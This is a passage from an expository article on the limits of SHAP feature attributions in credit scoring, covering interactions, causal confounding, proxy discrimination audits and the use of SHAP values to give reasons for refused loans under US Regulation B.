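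Kumar and colleagues describe another way interactions hide information. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the features share the result equally, whatever their values. For an applicant with values of 10 and 0.2, the output is 2 and each feature gets 1. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are easy to interpret for models that add up their features and much less so for others.

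The strongest critics are Huang and Marques-Silva, who have published a series of examples with various co-authors. In one from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a small tree has two yes/no features, and all four combinations are equally common:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
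| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the first feature is 1, which determines the output whatever the value of the second feature. Yet the first feature has a SHAP value of 0 and the second has a SHAP value of 0.25. The first feature's value is 0 because revealing it before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and SHAP averages the two changes. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs, so the problem is not limited to small tables.

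The proposed corrected scores apply the Shapley formula to a different v. Here v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. For the table above, the corrected scores are 1 and 0. For the applicant with two mortgage flags, neither flag alone guarantees a score of 0 but the pair does, so each gets 0.5. A feature's corrected score is zero only if the feature is irrelevant, meaning it belongs to no smallest set of features that guarantees the output.

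Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, none of them about credit. They used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings. It takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these shares with more weight on the top. The average for the top five features ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. They report essentially no correlation between the two rankings, which is a fair summary for the larger datasets, but the iris score is high even for a dataset with only four features.

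The disagreement also doesn't show that the SHAP rankings are wrong, because the corrected scores measure something different. They describe which features would keep an output unchanged if they were fixed, while SHAP describes why the output differs from the average. A boosted model's log-odds score changes slightly with almost any change in its inputs, so a lender using the corrected scores would have to choose how much change to tolerate, or explain the decision to approve or refuse instead. The corrected scores have no sign, and they can count a feature as relevant because of a value that hardly any applicant has. For complex models, the program checks its guarantees only on a sample of cases. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their examples prove that a feature with a low SHAP value can still be relevant,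 but they don't show how often the top features of a credit model are the wrong ones.

### What happens close to the applicant

A feature can have a positive SHAP value even when increasing it would lower the score, although people often take a positive value to mean that the score would rise. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single standard normal feature x and the model 2 − (x − 1)². Its average output is 0 and its output at x = 1 is 2, so the SHAP value there is 2. The model 2x has the same average and the same output at x = 1, so it gives the same SHAP value. A small increase in x from 1 raises the output of 2x but lowers the output of the first model, which peaks at x = 1.

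Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of example into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in *PNAS*. Suppose someone sees a feature's SHAP value and has to decide whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output. The theorem says that for any rule this person might use, there are models for which the rule does no better than random guessing. It makes two main assumptions:

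- **The explanation method is complete and linear.** These are the efficiency and linearity axioms, which SHAP satisfies.
- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It has to include models that can behave in different ways near the applicant while giving the same explanation. Neural networks easily qualify.

Interventional SHAP uses the model's outputs for the applicant and for combinations of the applicant's feature values with those of background applicants. If an applicant uses 90% of a credit limit and the background applicants use between 10% and 50%, SHAP never evaluates the model at 91%. Two models could agree on every combination SHAP evaluates, and so produce the same SHAP values for that applicant, but differ at 91%.

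The theorem doesn't apply to logistic regression, which is too simple a class of models. A feature's interventional SHAP value there is β(x − mean), so anyone who knows whether the applicant is above or below average can work out the sign of β. For other models, the theorem describes a worst case and doesn't imply that SHAP values are usually uninformative about small changes. Many credit models also constrain features such as missed payments so that more of them can never lower the predicted risk, so the direction of the effect is known without SHAP. To find out what a model does at 91%, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it with that value.

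### A test on synthetic credit data

Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, tested SHAP on a much larger scale at the Banco de España, Spain's central bank. With real loans, nobody knows the true importance of each feature, so they generated 250 artificial datasets in which they controlled it. The datasets had about 50,000 to 150,000 applicants each, 71 features on average, and default rates of 3% to 7%.

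For every feature, they drew values from one distribution for defaulters and another for everyone else. They set four quantities, each between 0 and 1: how much the two distributions overlapped, the share of values they disturbed with noise, the share they moved to the wrong applicant, and the share they deleted. The lower the sum of the four, the more important the feature. They trained an XGBoost model and a neural network on each dataset and ranked the features twice, once by mean absolute SHAP and once by permutation importance, the average fall in AUROC after shuffling a feature's values.

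They compared each ranking with the true one by rank-biased overlap, once with the weight spread over the whole list and once with about three-quarters of it on the top ten features. The averages were:

| Model and emphasis | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, whole ranking | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| XGBoost, top features | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network, whole ranking | 0.840 | 0.836 |
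| Neural network, top features | 0.558 | 0.555 |

SHAP did better than permutation importance for XGBoost. The differences for the neural network were small and not statistically significant. The sizes of the importance scores showed the same pattern. For XGBoost, their correlation with the sum of the four quantities averaged −0.80 for SHAP and −0.62 for permutation importance, where −1 would be ideal. For the neural network, the averages were −0.58 and −0.53.

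The scores for the whole ranking are less impressive than they look, because even two random rankings of 71 features could score around 0.7, depending on how the calculation treats the end of the list. The scores for the top features are more informative, since random rankings would get only about 0.19. A SHAP score of 0.663 is far better than chance but leaves room for large errors. In one dataset that Alonso and Carbó show in detail, SHAP ranked the most important feature first but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th.

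Some of these errors may come from the trained models rather than from SHAP. The true ranking describes how the researchers made the data, not what the models compute. If XGBoost failed to learn a useful feature, a faithful explanation would rank that feature low, and this would count as an error in the test. The results fit this interpretation. XGBoost predicted better than the neural network (average AUROC 0.881 against 0.831), and its explanations matched the true ranking better. When Alonso and Carbó deliberately trained weaker XGBoost models on 20 of the datasets, the match generally got worse as accuracy fell. The true ranking is also partly a matter of definition, because it assumes that equal amounts of overlap, noise, misplacement and deletion do equal damage.

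The test also leaves out the hardest problem, which is correlated features. Correlations between the features were only −10% to 10%, so interventional and observational SHAP would have given nearly the same values, and few features could have substituted for one another. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that real credit data have stronger correlations and leave them for later research. Their results are good evidence that SHAP rankings of an accurate XGBoost model reflect the strength of unrelated features reasonably well, but they don't show how SHAP would divide importance among related features such as six monthly bills.

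### Transparent models instead of explanations

Some researchers think lenders should avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation of a complex model would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere. Rudin adds that for tables of meaningful features, such as credit files, complex models often predict little better than transparent ones.

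The first part of the argument applies most directly to methods that approximate a complex model with a simple one. SHAP values add up exactly to an applicant's score rather than approximating it, but they do lose information. For a model with 23 features, SHAP reduces more than eight million values of v to 23 numbers, and many different models could produce the same 23.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On the Lending Club loans that Schwartz and colleagues studied, a transparent explainable boosting machine had a slightly higher AUROC than XGBoost. XGBoost did far better than logistic regression in Bussmann and colleagues' study of European firms, but plain logistic regression doesn't show how accurate transparent models can be. A lender can find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with a transparent model by training both kinds on its own loans.

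Using a transparent model also removes most of the difficulties described above. A model that adds up one curve per feature has no interactions, so the order in which features are revealed makes no difference, contributions can't cancel, and impossible combinations don't distort the SHAP values. SHAP values describe such a model exactly, but the lender could also read each feature's effect directly from its curve.

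The main reply to Rudin is that transparent models that fit equally well can also differ in which variables matter. Breiman's example of the Rashomon effect was linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations usually fit almost as well as the best one but differ in which variables matter. Likewise, one scorecard could use the August bill and another the September bill. The theorem about collinear features applies to scorecard weights as well as SHAP values.

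Rudin is more hopeful, arguing that if many different models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. A lender with a transparent scorecard knows exactly how the scorecard uses the September bill, and can choose that bill deliberately because it is more recent. But the lender still can't conclude from the scorecard that the August bill is less useful for predicting default.

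## Whether the highest-ranked features cause default

A lender can know exactly how its model uses a feature without knowing whether changing that feature would prevent defaults. The feature may cause default, result from something else that causes default, or reflect the lender's own earlier judgement of the borrower. All three kinds of feature help predict default, so any of them can rank highly.

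### Three causal questions

Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 euros a month. "What if the income were 4,000?" can mean three different things:

- **Editing the input.** Someone types 4,000 into the program and leaves the rest of the file alone. How does the score change?
- **Changing the borrower's life.** The applicant gets a raise, pays down a credit card, and several features change together. How does the score change?
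- **Preventing default.** The applicant gets the raise. Does the chance of default change?

Interventional SHAP describes only how changing a model's inputs affects its output. In the real world, the outcome being predicted may even cause the features, as Janzing and colleagues point out. For example, a borrower who is about to default may first use up the rest of their credit limit.

### A credit limit that predicts default without causing it

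Suppose each customer has a hidden level of risk, R, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and default depends on nothing else. The bank's staff have a rough idea of R and give safer customers higher limits, so

L = −R + noise

where L is the credit limit measured from its average, and the noise is independent of R and also has a variance of 1. The covariance of L and R is −1 and the variance of L is 2, so the best linear prediction of R from the limit is −L/2.

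A customer whose limit is 2 above average gets a score of −1. The limit's SHAP value is also −1, which correctly describes the model. But if the bank raises the limit by another 2, the score falls to −2 while the customer's risk stays the same. A bank that used this model to set limits would wrongly conclude that raising any customer's limit reduces their risk.

The weight is also wrong if the limit does affect risk. Suppose each extra unit of credit raises risk by c, because some people borrow more than they can repay. The model's weight is then c − 0.5, which is too low. For an interest rate, the weight is too high. If the bank charges riskier customers more, setting the rate at R plus the same kind of noise, and each unit of interest raises risk by c, the weight is c + 0.5.

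| True effect of one more unit | Model's weight on the limit | Model's weight on the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the limit has the wrong sign. In the third, its SHAP value is zero for everyone, although it has a large effect on default. The interest rate always has a believable sign, which makes its error harder to notice. When its true effect is 0.2, the model overstates it by a factor of three and a half.

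Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated the same problem for a company that sells subscriptions in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation. The company's salespeople give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. The top three features in the SHAP ranking of an XGBoost model of renewals were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs a customer had reported. Larger discounts lowered the predicted chance of renewal but slightly raised the true chance. More advertising and more bug reports raised the predicted chance but had no effect on the true chance.

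### Limits, rates and other people's scores

The credit limit, which ranked first in 96 of Lin and Wang's 100 models of the Taiwanese data, is also the feature in that dataset that most clearly records a decision by the bank. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) describe it as set in advance, often based on income, family finances and past transactions. Some of its importance therefore probably comes from what the bank already believed about the customer. The ranking is not evidence that either cutting or raising limits would reduce defaults.

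An outside credit score, which is another organisation's assessment of the borrower, can predict default without causing it. In *Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP* (2025), the model relies mainly on these scores and the loan amount, and a higher score lowers the predicted risk. Correcting a clerical error in a score might change the lender's decision, but it would not give the borrower any more money to repay the loan.

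### A cause with no importance

A feature can also cause default and have no importance in the model, if it works entirely through another feature. The applicant in the earlier linear example uses 90% of a credit limit, against an average of 40%, and earns 3,000 euros a month, against an average of 4,000. Suppose income affects default only through utilisation, and a pay cut of 1,000 euros raises utilisation by 0.2 because people cover the gap with their cards. Each unit of utilisation adds 1.5 to the log-odds of default, so the pay cut adds 0.3.

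A model with both features will learn a weight of 1.5 for utilisation and zero for income, because income adds nothing once utilisation is known. Lowering only the income input leaves the score unchanged, so income's interventional SHAP value is zero for every applicant. But an actual pay cut of 1,000 euros increases utilisation, which raises both the score and the true log-odds of default by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. An economist who dropped income from a theory of default because of its low rank would omit a real cause.

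*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) gives a medical example in which genes affect whether someone smokes, and a model predicts lung cancer from smoking. A method that credits only the features the model uses directly assigns the genes zero credit, although they are part of the reason for the prediction.

### Repayment is known only for approved applicants

Lenders usually train on loans they made, because refused applicants never had the chance to repay. This can create associations that do not exist among applicants as a whole. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, and half, independently, have a good reference that the loan officer reads but does not record. The true default rates would be:

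| | Good reference | No good reference |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 5% | 30% |
| Low income | 10% | 40% |

A high income lowers the risk in both columns. Across all applicants, the default rate would be 17.5% for those with high incomes and 25% for those with low incomes.

Now suppose the lender approves anyone with a high income or a good reference. Every approved applicant with a low income then has a good reference, so their default rate is 10%. Applicants with high incomes are approved with or without a good reference, so their rate is still 17.5%. A model trained on these loans will predict a higher risk of default for applicants with high incomes, and its SHAP values will accurately reflect this.

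If the loan officer had recorded the references, the lender could compare approved applicants who all have a reference, and would find the correct 5% and 10%. It would still know nothing about low earners without a reference, since it never lent to any. To learn about them, it could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accept the extra losses.

### Why repeating the modelling does not help

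Averaging SHAP values over many models reduces the part of the error that varies from model to model, but the error in the credit-limit example doesn't vary. If the bank could observe each customer's risk directly, a model trained on 10,000 customers would estimate the limit's weight with a standard error of about 0.005, so nearly every model would have a weight between −0.51 and −0.49. Averaging 25 of them would bring the estimate closer to −0.5, although the true effect is zero.

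Selection frequency fails in the same way. The limit's estimated weight is about 100 standard errors from zero, so a selector that requires two standard errors would keep the limit in every run. Real default labels are noisier, but with more loans the frequency would still approach 100%, because more data strengthens the evidence that the limit is associated with default. It doesn't show the lender whether the limit affects default.

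Adding features helps only if they capture the hidden risk itself. If the bank adds other signs of R, each as noisy as the limit, the best weight on each of the k features, including the limit, is −1/(k + 1). The limit's weight shrinks from −0.50 alone to −0.33 with one other feature and −0.09 with nine others. It never reaches zero, and its size depends on the other features even though the limit's true effect doesn't change.

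Selection can favour a feature that has no effect, as when the lasso selected a blend of two useful features. According to Dillon and colleagues, XGBoost can do the same because it penalises complex models. In the subscription simulation, it used advertising spending as a summary of product usage and how recently the product had been upgraded, both of which did affect renewal.

### What would show an effect

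The model in the simulation got one effect right, that of the regional economy, which was unrelated to the other features and to anything hidden that affected renewal. Few credit features are like that, but a lender can create one by experiment. If the bank in the example changed limits at random for some customers, their limits would no longer depend on R. A model trained on those customers would learn the true effect, and its SHAP values for the limit would have a causal meaning.

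Without an experiment, the lender can sometimes adjust for the common causes. Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning, which in the credit-limit example would work like this if the bank had recorded R:

1. Predict the limit from R. The prediction is −R, and what remains is the noise.
2. Predict the outcome from R. Since risk depends only on R, what remains is unrelated to the limit.
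3. Test whether the two remainders are related. They are not, so the estimated effect is zero.

In the simulation, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). It could not have corrected the estimate for discounts, because the customer's need for the product was unmeasured.

A bank is in a better position than most companies because it may have stored the data it used to set each limit. But if it set limits strictly by formula, step 1 leaves nothing to test. The bank could instead compare customers just above and just below a threshold in the formula, who are similar in risk but have different limits.

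### Shapley values with causal knowledge

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the Shapley formula itself.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom. They average only over orders that reveal known causes before their effects, rather than over every order of revealing the features. The analyst needs only a partial order, such as age before education. They still fill in the unknown features observationally.

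*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) still averages over every feature order, but fills in unknown features with the values they would take if someone had set the known ones. Setting income then changes utilisation, but not the reverse. This method also needs a partial causal order, and the analyst has to say whether correlated features with no order between them affect each other or share a hidden cause.

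The methods give these SHAP values for the applicant with low income and high utilisation. In the last two columns, income and utilisation have the same correlation, but only because a hidden factor, such as illness, affects both.

| Method | Income affects utilisation: income | Income affects utilisation: utilisation | Hidden cause: income | Hidden cause: utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
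| Observational | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Asymmetric | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Causal | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 |

Only the asymmetric method gives income the full 0.30 that the pay cut added to the score. The causal method gives it half, because utilisation is revealed before income in half the orders. If a hidden cause explains the link between income and utilisation, changing income would not change utilisation, so income should get no credit, which is the result under the causal method but not the asymmetric one.

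Heskes and colleagues also point out that asymmetric values can change when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. In the earlier example of two mortgage flags that raise the score only when they differ, suppose all four combinations are equally common. When an applicant's flags differ, each flag gets a value of 0.25. If the analyst declares that the reported mortgage comes first, its value drops to 0 and the other flag's rises to 0.5, even though the two flags are statistically independent.

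None of the four methods helps with the credit limit. The limit is the model's only feature, so there is only one order in which to add features and there are no other features' values to fill in. All four methods give −1 because they explain the model's score rather than what causes default.

In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) explain the outcome instead. In their do-Shapley values, v(S) is the average outcome that would follow if someone set the features in S to the applicant's values. The limit's do-Shapley value is zero because setting the limit does not change R.

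But the bank could not work this out from its own data. The method needs a full causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from every cause to each of its direct effects and a mark wherever two variables share a hidden cause. Jung and colleagues prove that ordinary data are enough if no variable shares a hidden cause with something it directly affects. The limit and default share R, so the bank could meet this condition only by assuming that the limit has no effect on default, which is what it wanted to find out. A weight of −0.3 is equally consistent with a harmful limit given mainly to safe customers and a protective limit given at random.

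Computation is now a smaller obstacle. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, train one causal model of all the variables instead of deriving a separate formula for each subset of features. They explained a simulated case with 100 variables in about 21 minutes. They warn that the results are sensitive to mistakes in the causal graph. A graph for a credit file with 200 bureau variables could contain many mistakes.

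Few papers apply causal methods to credit. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses the German Credit data to advise an invented applicant just below a bank's threshold, a task that requires causal information. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) applies causal methods to credit ratings but uses a different kind of score. Rozenfeld argues for using causal information even when it rests on assumptions, because methods that leave it out also make assumptions. That is reasonable provided the lender publishes the assumed causal graph with the values, so that readers can tell which parts of the result come from the loan data and which come from the analyst's assumptions.

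### A protected characteristic with a SHAP value of zero

If a lender removes gender or race from its model, that characteristic's interventional SHAP value is zero for everyone. The model can still give one group worse scores through proxies, which are features correlated with the characteristic. This is the mediator problem with gender or race in the place of income.

A low SHAP value for a characteristic such as race does not show that a model gives groups similar outcomes, even when the characteristic is one of the model's inputs. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for testing neural networks, reports a SHAP importance of only 0.010 for race in a model trained on American census data to predict income. Yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

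Frye and colleagues found something similar for sex in the same census data. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest asymmetric value of any feature when they placed age, sex, race and native country before all other features in the ordering. Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy, mostly through marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours.

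A large asymmetric Shapley value for a characteristic such as gender doesn't show that the model is unfair, because the characteristic may affect the prediction through acceptable routes. To account for this, Frye and colleagues reverse the order. They first reveal the features through which the characteristic may legitimately act, then check whether the characteristic adds anything. In simulated university admissions, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, only because women applied more often to the competitive department. With the department revealed first, gender's value vanished. In a second simulation, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. The admission rates were almost the same as in the first simulation, at 64% for men and 36% for women, but gender kept a positive value.

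A lender could run this test with income in place of the department. It would need to record gender, which some lenders may not do, and someone would have to judge that income is a legitimate route, which no calculation can settle.

### The Brazilian postcode experiment

Vilarino and Vicente (2020), in *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, studied a proxy using real credit data. They trained an XGBoost model on 72,271 Brazilians to predict whether a payment of more than 100 reais would be over 90 days late within a year. Its ten features covered age, credit history, payment habits and the first three digits of the postcode. The model had an AUROC of 0.74 on later data. The dataset did not include race.

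The researchers averaged the postcode's signed SHAP values within each postcode area and compared the averages with 2010 census data. These averages had an 83% correlation with the share of residents who did not describe themselves as white, while the average predicted risk in each area had a correlation of only 48%. This is a good use of SHAP because it isolates the postcode's contribution to the model's predictions from everything else that differs between areas. The usual mean absolute SHAP over all applicants would have shown only that the postcode was important.

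The researchers then changed only the postcodes of people in the state of São Paulo, where 36% of residents are not white, to ones in Bahia, where 78% are not. Credit scores fell in 99.8% of cases. This shows how editing an input affects the score, but it does not predict what would happen to someone who moved to Bahia, because their job and debts might change too.

Finally, they replaced the postcode with the area's racial composition and retrained the model. The new model's accuracy and error rates were almost identical to the original's at every threshold, and racial composition had the same SHAP rank and average importance as the postcode had.

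Vilarino and Vicente acknowledge that this match could have other explanations. Poorer areas of Brazil also tend to have fewer white residents, and the experiment did not test whether average local income could replace the postcode equally well, so it doesn't show that the model responds to race rather than poverty. But in either case, residents of less white areas get worse scores for their address. Race was never in the model, so its SHAP value would be zero.

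### Audits that use SHAP

Navya and colleagues looked for proxies for gender in the Taiwanese credit card file. They trained 12 versions of a default model without gender, and all 12 passed three standard fairness tests. They then trained other models to predict each customer's gender from the remaining features, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.65. Among the financial features, the credit limit and the latest bill were especially useful for predicting gender.

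The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the default models contain hidden bias. An AUROC of 0.65 is modestly better than guessing, and the results were better when the features included age and marital status. This shows that a default model could partly reconstruct gender, but not that it uses this information to either group's disadvantage. A more direct check is to compare women's and men's average signed SHAP values for each feature. Because SHAP values add up to the score, these differences add up to the gap between the groups' average scores, so the lender can see which features produce the gap.

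The differences can also cancel out. If the credit limit adds 0.10 to women's average log-odds relative to men's and payment history subtracts 0.10, the average scores are equal. Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a test for such cases, called the "Equal Treatment Inspector". It uses only the model's SHAP values to predict the protected characteristic. If the predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

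Ferrara defines equal treatment as the absence of even indirect dependence on the protected characteristic, a standard so strict that hardly any credit-scoring model would pass. In a logistic regression, SHAP values are rescaled features, so the inspector has the same information as if it saw every feature the model uses. If women have fewer missed payments, the inspector will predict sex better than chance even though the model counts a missed payment the same for everyone. The thesis also includes a method that first removes whatever the legitimate features explain, which seems more useful to a lender.

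Caraker and colleagues prove that when a proxy and a legitimate feature are strongly correlated, an audit of a single model can be close to a coin flip. For example, an auditor might flag any model that ranks postcode above income. If the two features are nearly interchangeable, retraining the model with another seed may reverse their order, and therefore the audit's verdict, while hardly changing applicants' scores.

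Postcode and income are rarely such close substitutes, but the Brazilian experiment shows that feature rankings can mislead an auditor. One who looked only for a high-ranking postcode would have flagged the first model and cleared the second, although the two made practically the same predictions.

Averaging over many models would make such a verdict more stable, but the auditor would still have to decide whether the feature's use is justified. Sonna and Grastien (2025) make that judgement explicit in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. They look for features that act as unjustified proxies in a single decision, and illustrate their method on the German Credit dataset. The method requires a rule that matches people of equal "aptitude" across groups, such as men and women equally able to repay. Someone has to supply that rule, and a lender whose data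 already reflect unequal treatment can't simply estimate it from past loans.

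## Explaining a single refused application

A refused applicant asks about one decision, whereas auditors look for patterns across many applicants. Mean absolute SHAP and selection frequency are the same for every applicant, so neither can explain why the lender refused a particular person.

### When the leading feature helped the applicant

The earlier linear model gives a log-odds score of −2 + 1.5 × utilisation + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × income, with income in thousands of euros a month. As before, a quarter of applicants have two missed payments and the rest have none, which gives missed payments a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.60. If the average distance from the mean is 0.2 for utilisation and 1 for income, their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.30 and 0.50, so missed payments rank first globally.

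The lender refuses anyone with a score above −2.5, which is a default risk of 7.6%. Clara, an invented applicant, uses 70% of her credit limit, has never missed a payment and earns 2,500 euros a month. Her score is −2.2, a risk of 10%, so the lender refuses her. Relative to the average applicant, her SHAP values are +0.75 for income, +0.45 for utilisation and −0.40 for missed payments. Missed payments rank first globally but lowered Clara's score, so a refusal letter based on the global ranking would wrongly cite them as a reason.

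This mistake would be common. If the lender refuses half of all applicants, and those refused average 0.8 missed payments, then 60% of them have none. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a rare bankruptcy flag can decide one person's case and still rank near the bottom globally.

### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to reasons. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the regulation issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough.

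The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds detail that matters for anyone using SHAP:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal factor because its link to creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is acceptable.
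- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- No single method of choosing the reasons is compulsory.

The lender therefore has to report the features its model used, whether or not they cause default. SHAP values are suited to this, but they cover only the model's part of the decision. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason. If the model passes an applicant and a loan officer then refuses the application, the lender has to give the reasons from the officer's review.

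*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample letters if the listed reasons were inaccurate or too general. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

The withdrawal probably changed less than it seems to, because the regulation itself has much the same rule about checklists. Its appendix of sample letters, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, says that a lender does not satisfy the duty by ticking the closest listed factor if it actually used a different one.

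The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. For the proxy audits described earlier, the most important change is the removal of the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. According to the National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, plaintiffs have asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the amendments.

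### From SHAP values to a letter

A lender can turn one applicant's SHAP values into reasons as follows:

1. Compute the applicant's interventional SHAP values for the deployed model, on the log-odds scale, against a chosen reference group.
2. Add up, with their signs, the values of features that the letter will describe in a single phrase.
3. Discard every feature or group that lowered the score or left it unchanged.
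4. Rank the rest and name the largest, up to about four.

The first step requires interventional SHAP values because observational SHAP can assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model doesn't use. A letter could then name a factor that the lender never scored, which the commentary forbids.

The lender has to add the SHAP values of related features before discarding negative values, just as it has to add them before taking absolute values. Suppose an applicant's August bill has a SHAP value of +0.30, the September bill has −0.20 and utilisation has +0.25. If the lender discarded negative values first, the August bill would become the main reason for the refusal, although the two bills together raised the score by only 0.10, less than utilisation did.

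A lender can group factors too broadly. According to the appendix to Regulation B, a lender that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should name them separately. "Recent card balances" is a fair description of two monthly bills, but if a lender used "credit history" to cover late payments, the age of the oldest account and recent applications for credit, the applicant couldn't tell which of them was the problem.

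### Compared with whom?

The reasons also depend on the reference group. As in the earlier example, the average applicant has a utilisation of 40%, 0.5 missed payments and an income of 4,000 euros, and approved applicants average 30%, 0.2 and 5,000 euros. Suppose those who only just passed average 40%, 0.6 and 3,200 euros. Clara's SHAP values are:

| Reference group | Group's average score | Utilisation | Missed payments | Income |
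|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −3.00 | +0.45 | −0.40 | +0.75 |
| Approved applicants | −3.89 | +0.60 | −0.16 | +1.25 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −2.52 | +0.45 | −0.48 | +0.35 |

The main reason for Clara's refusal is income in the first two rows and utilisation in the third. People who only just pass also tend to have low incomes, so hers stands out less among them.

Regulation B permits both answers. The CFPB commentary accepts two methods for a scoring system, both of which find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. On a scorecard, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, so the first method corresponds to the third row of the table and the second to the first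 row. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

The choice of reference does little harm in Clara's case, because only two features raised her score and the letter would name both. With 80 features and room for four reasons, the choice could determine whether a feature appears in the letter.

Applicants who only just passed seem the best reference for explaining a refusal. Clara's three values in that row add up to 0.32, which is how far she is from applicants the lender narrowly accepted. This total is always positive for a refused applicant, so there is always at least one feature with a positive value to report.

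Comparing a refused applicant with all applicants can fail to identify any feature as a reason for the refusal. Suppose another lender uses the same model with a stricter cut-off of −3.5. An applicant with a utilisation of 38%, no missed payments and an income of 4,100 euros scores −3.48 and is narrowly refused. Yet this applicant is better than average on all three features, and all three SHAP values are negative.

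Comparing refused applicants with everyone approved always produces a reason, but most of the approved applicants were much safer than they needed to be. The group near the cut-off, however, may be small, which makes its averages noisy. It also changes whenever the lender moves the cut-off, so the reasons can change even when the model has not.

Boosted trees complicate the legal position because the commentary's two methods assume that each factor has its own points, which is true of a scorecard but not of a boosted model. SHAP is a natural extension of these methods, but the commentary gives no test of what counts as "substantially similar" when there are no separate points to compare.

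### Why a reason is not advice

To be approved, Clara needs to lower her score by 0.30. Any of these changes would do it:

- reducing her utilisation from 70% to 50%
- raising her income from 2,500 to 3,100 euros
- reducing utilisation to 60% and raising income to 2,800 euros

This kind of statement is a counterfactual explanation. It describes a changed version of the applicant's file that the same model would approve, usually one that differs as little as possible from the original. Missed payments can't appear in Clara's list because she has none to remove.

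The reasons for a refusal and the ways to reverse it can be completely different. Daniel, another invented applicant, has a utilisation of 30%, two missed payments and an income of 5,000 euros. He scores −2.45 and the lender refuses him by a margin of 0.05. Whether the lender compares him with all applicants or with those who only just passed, missed payments are the only feature with a positive SHAP value. He can't undo them, but he would pass if he lowered his utilisation from 30% to 26%, even though utilisation already counted in his favour.

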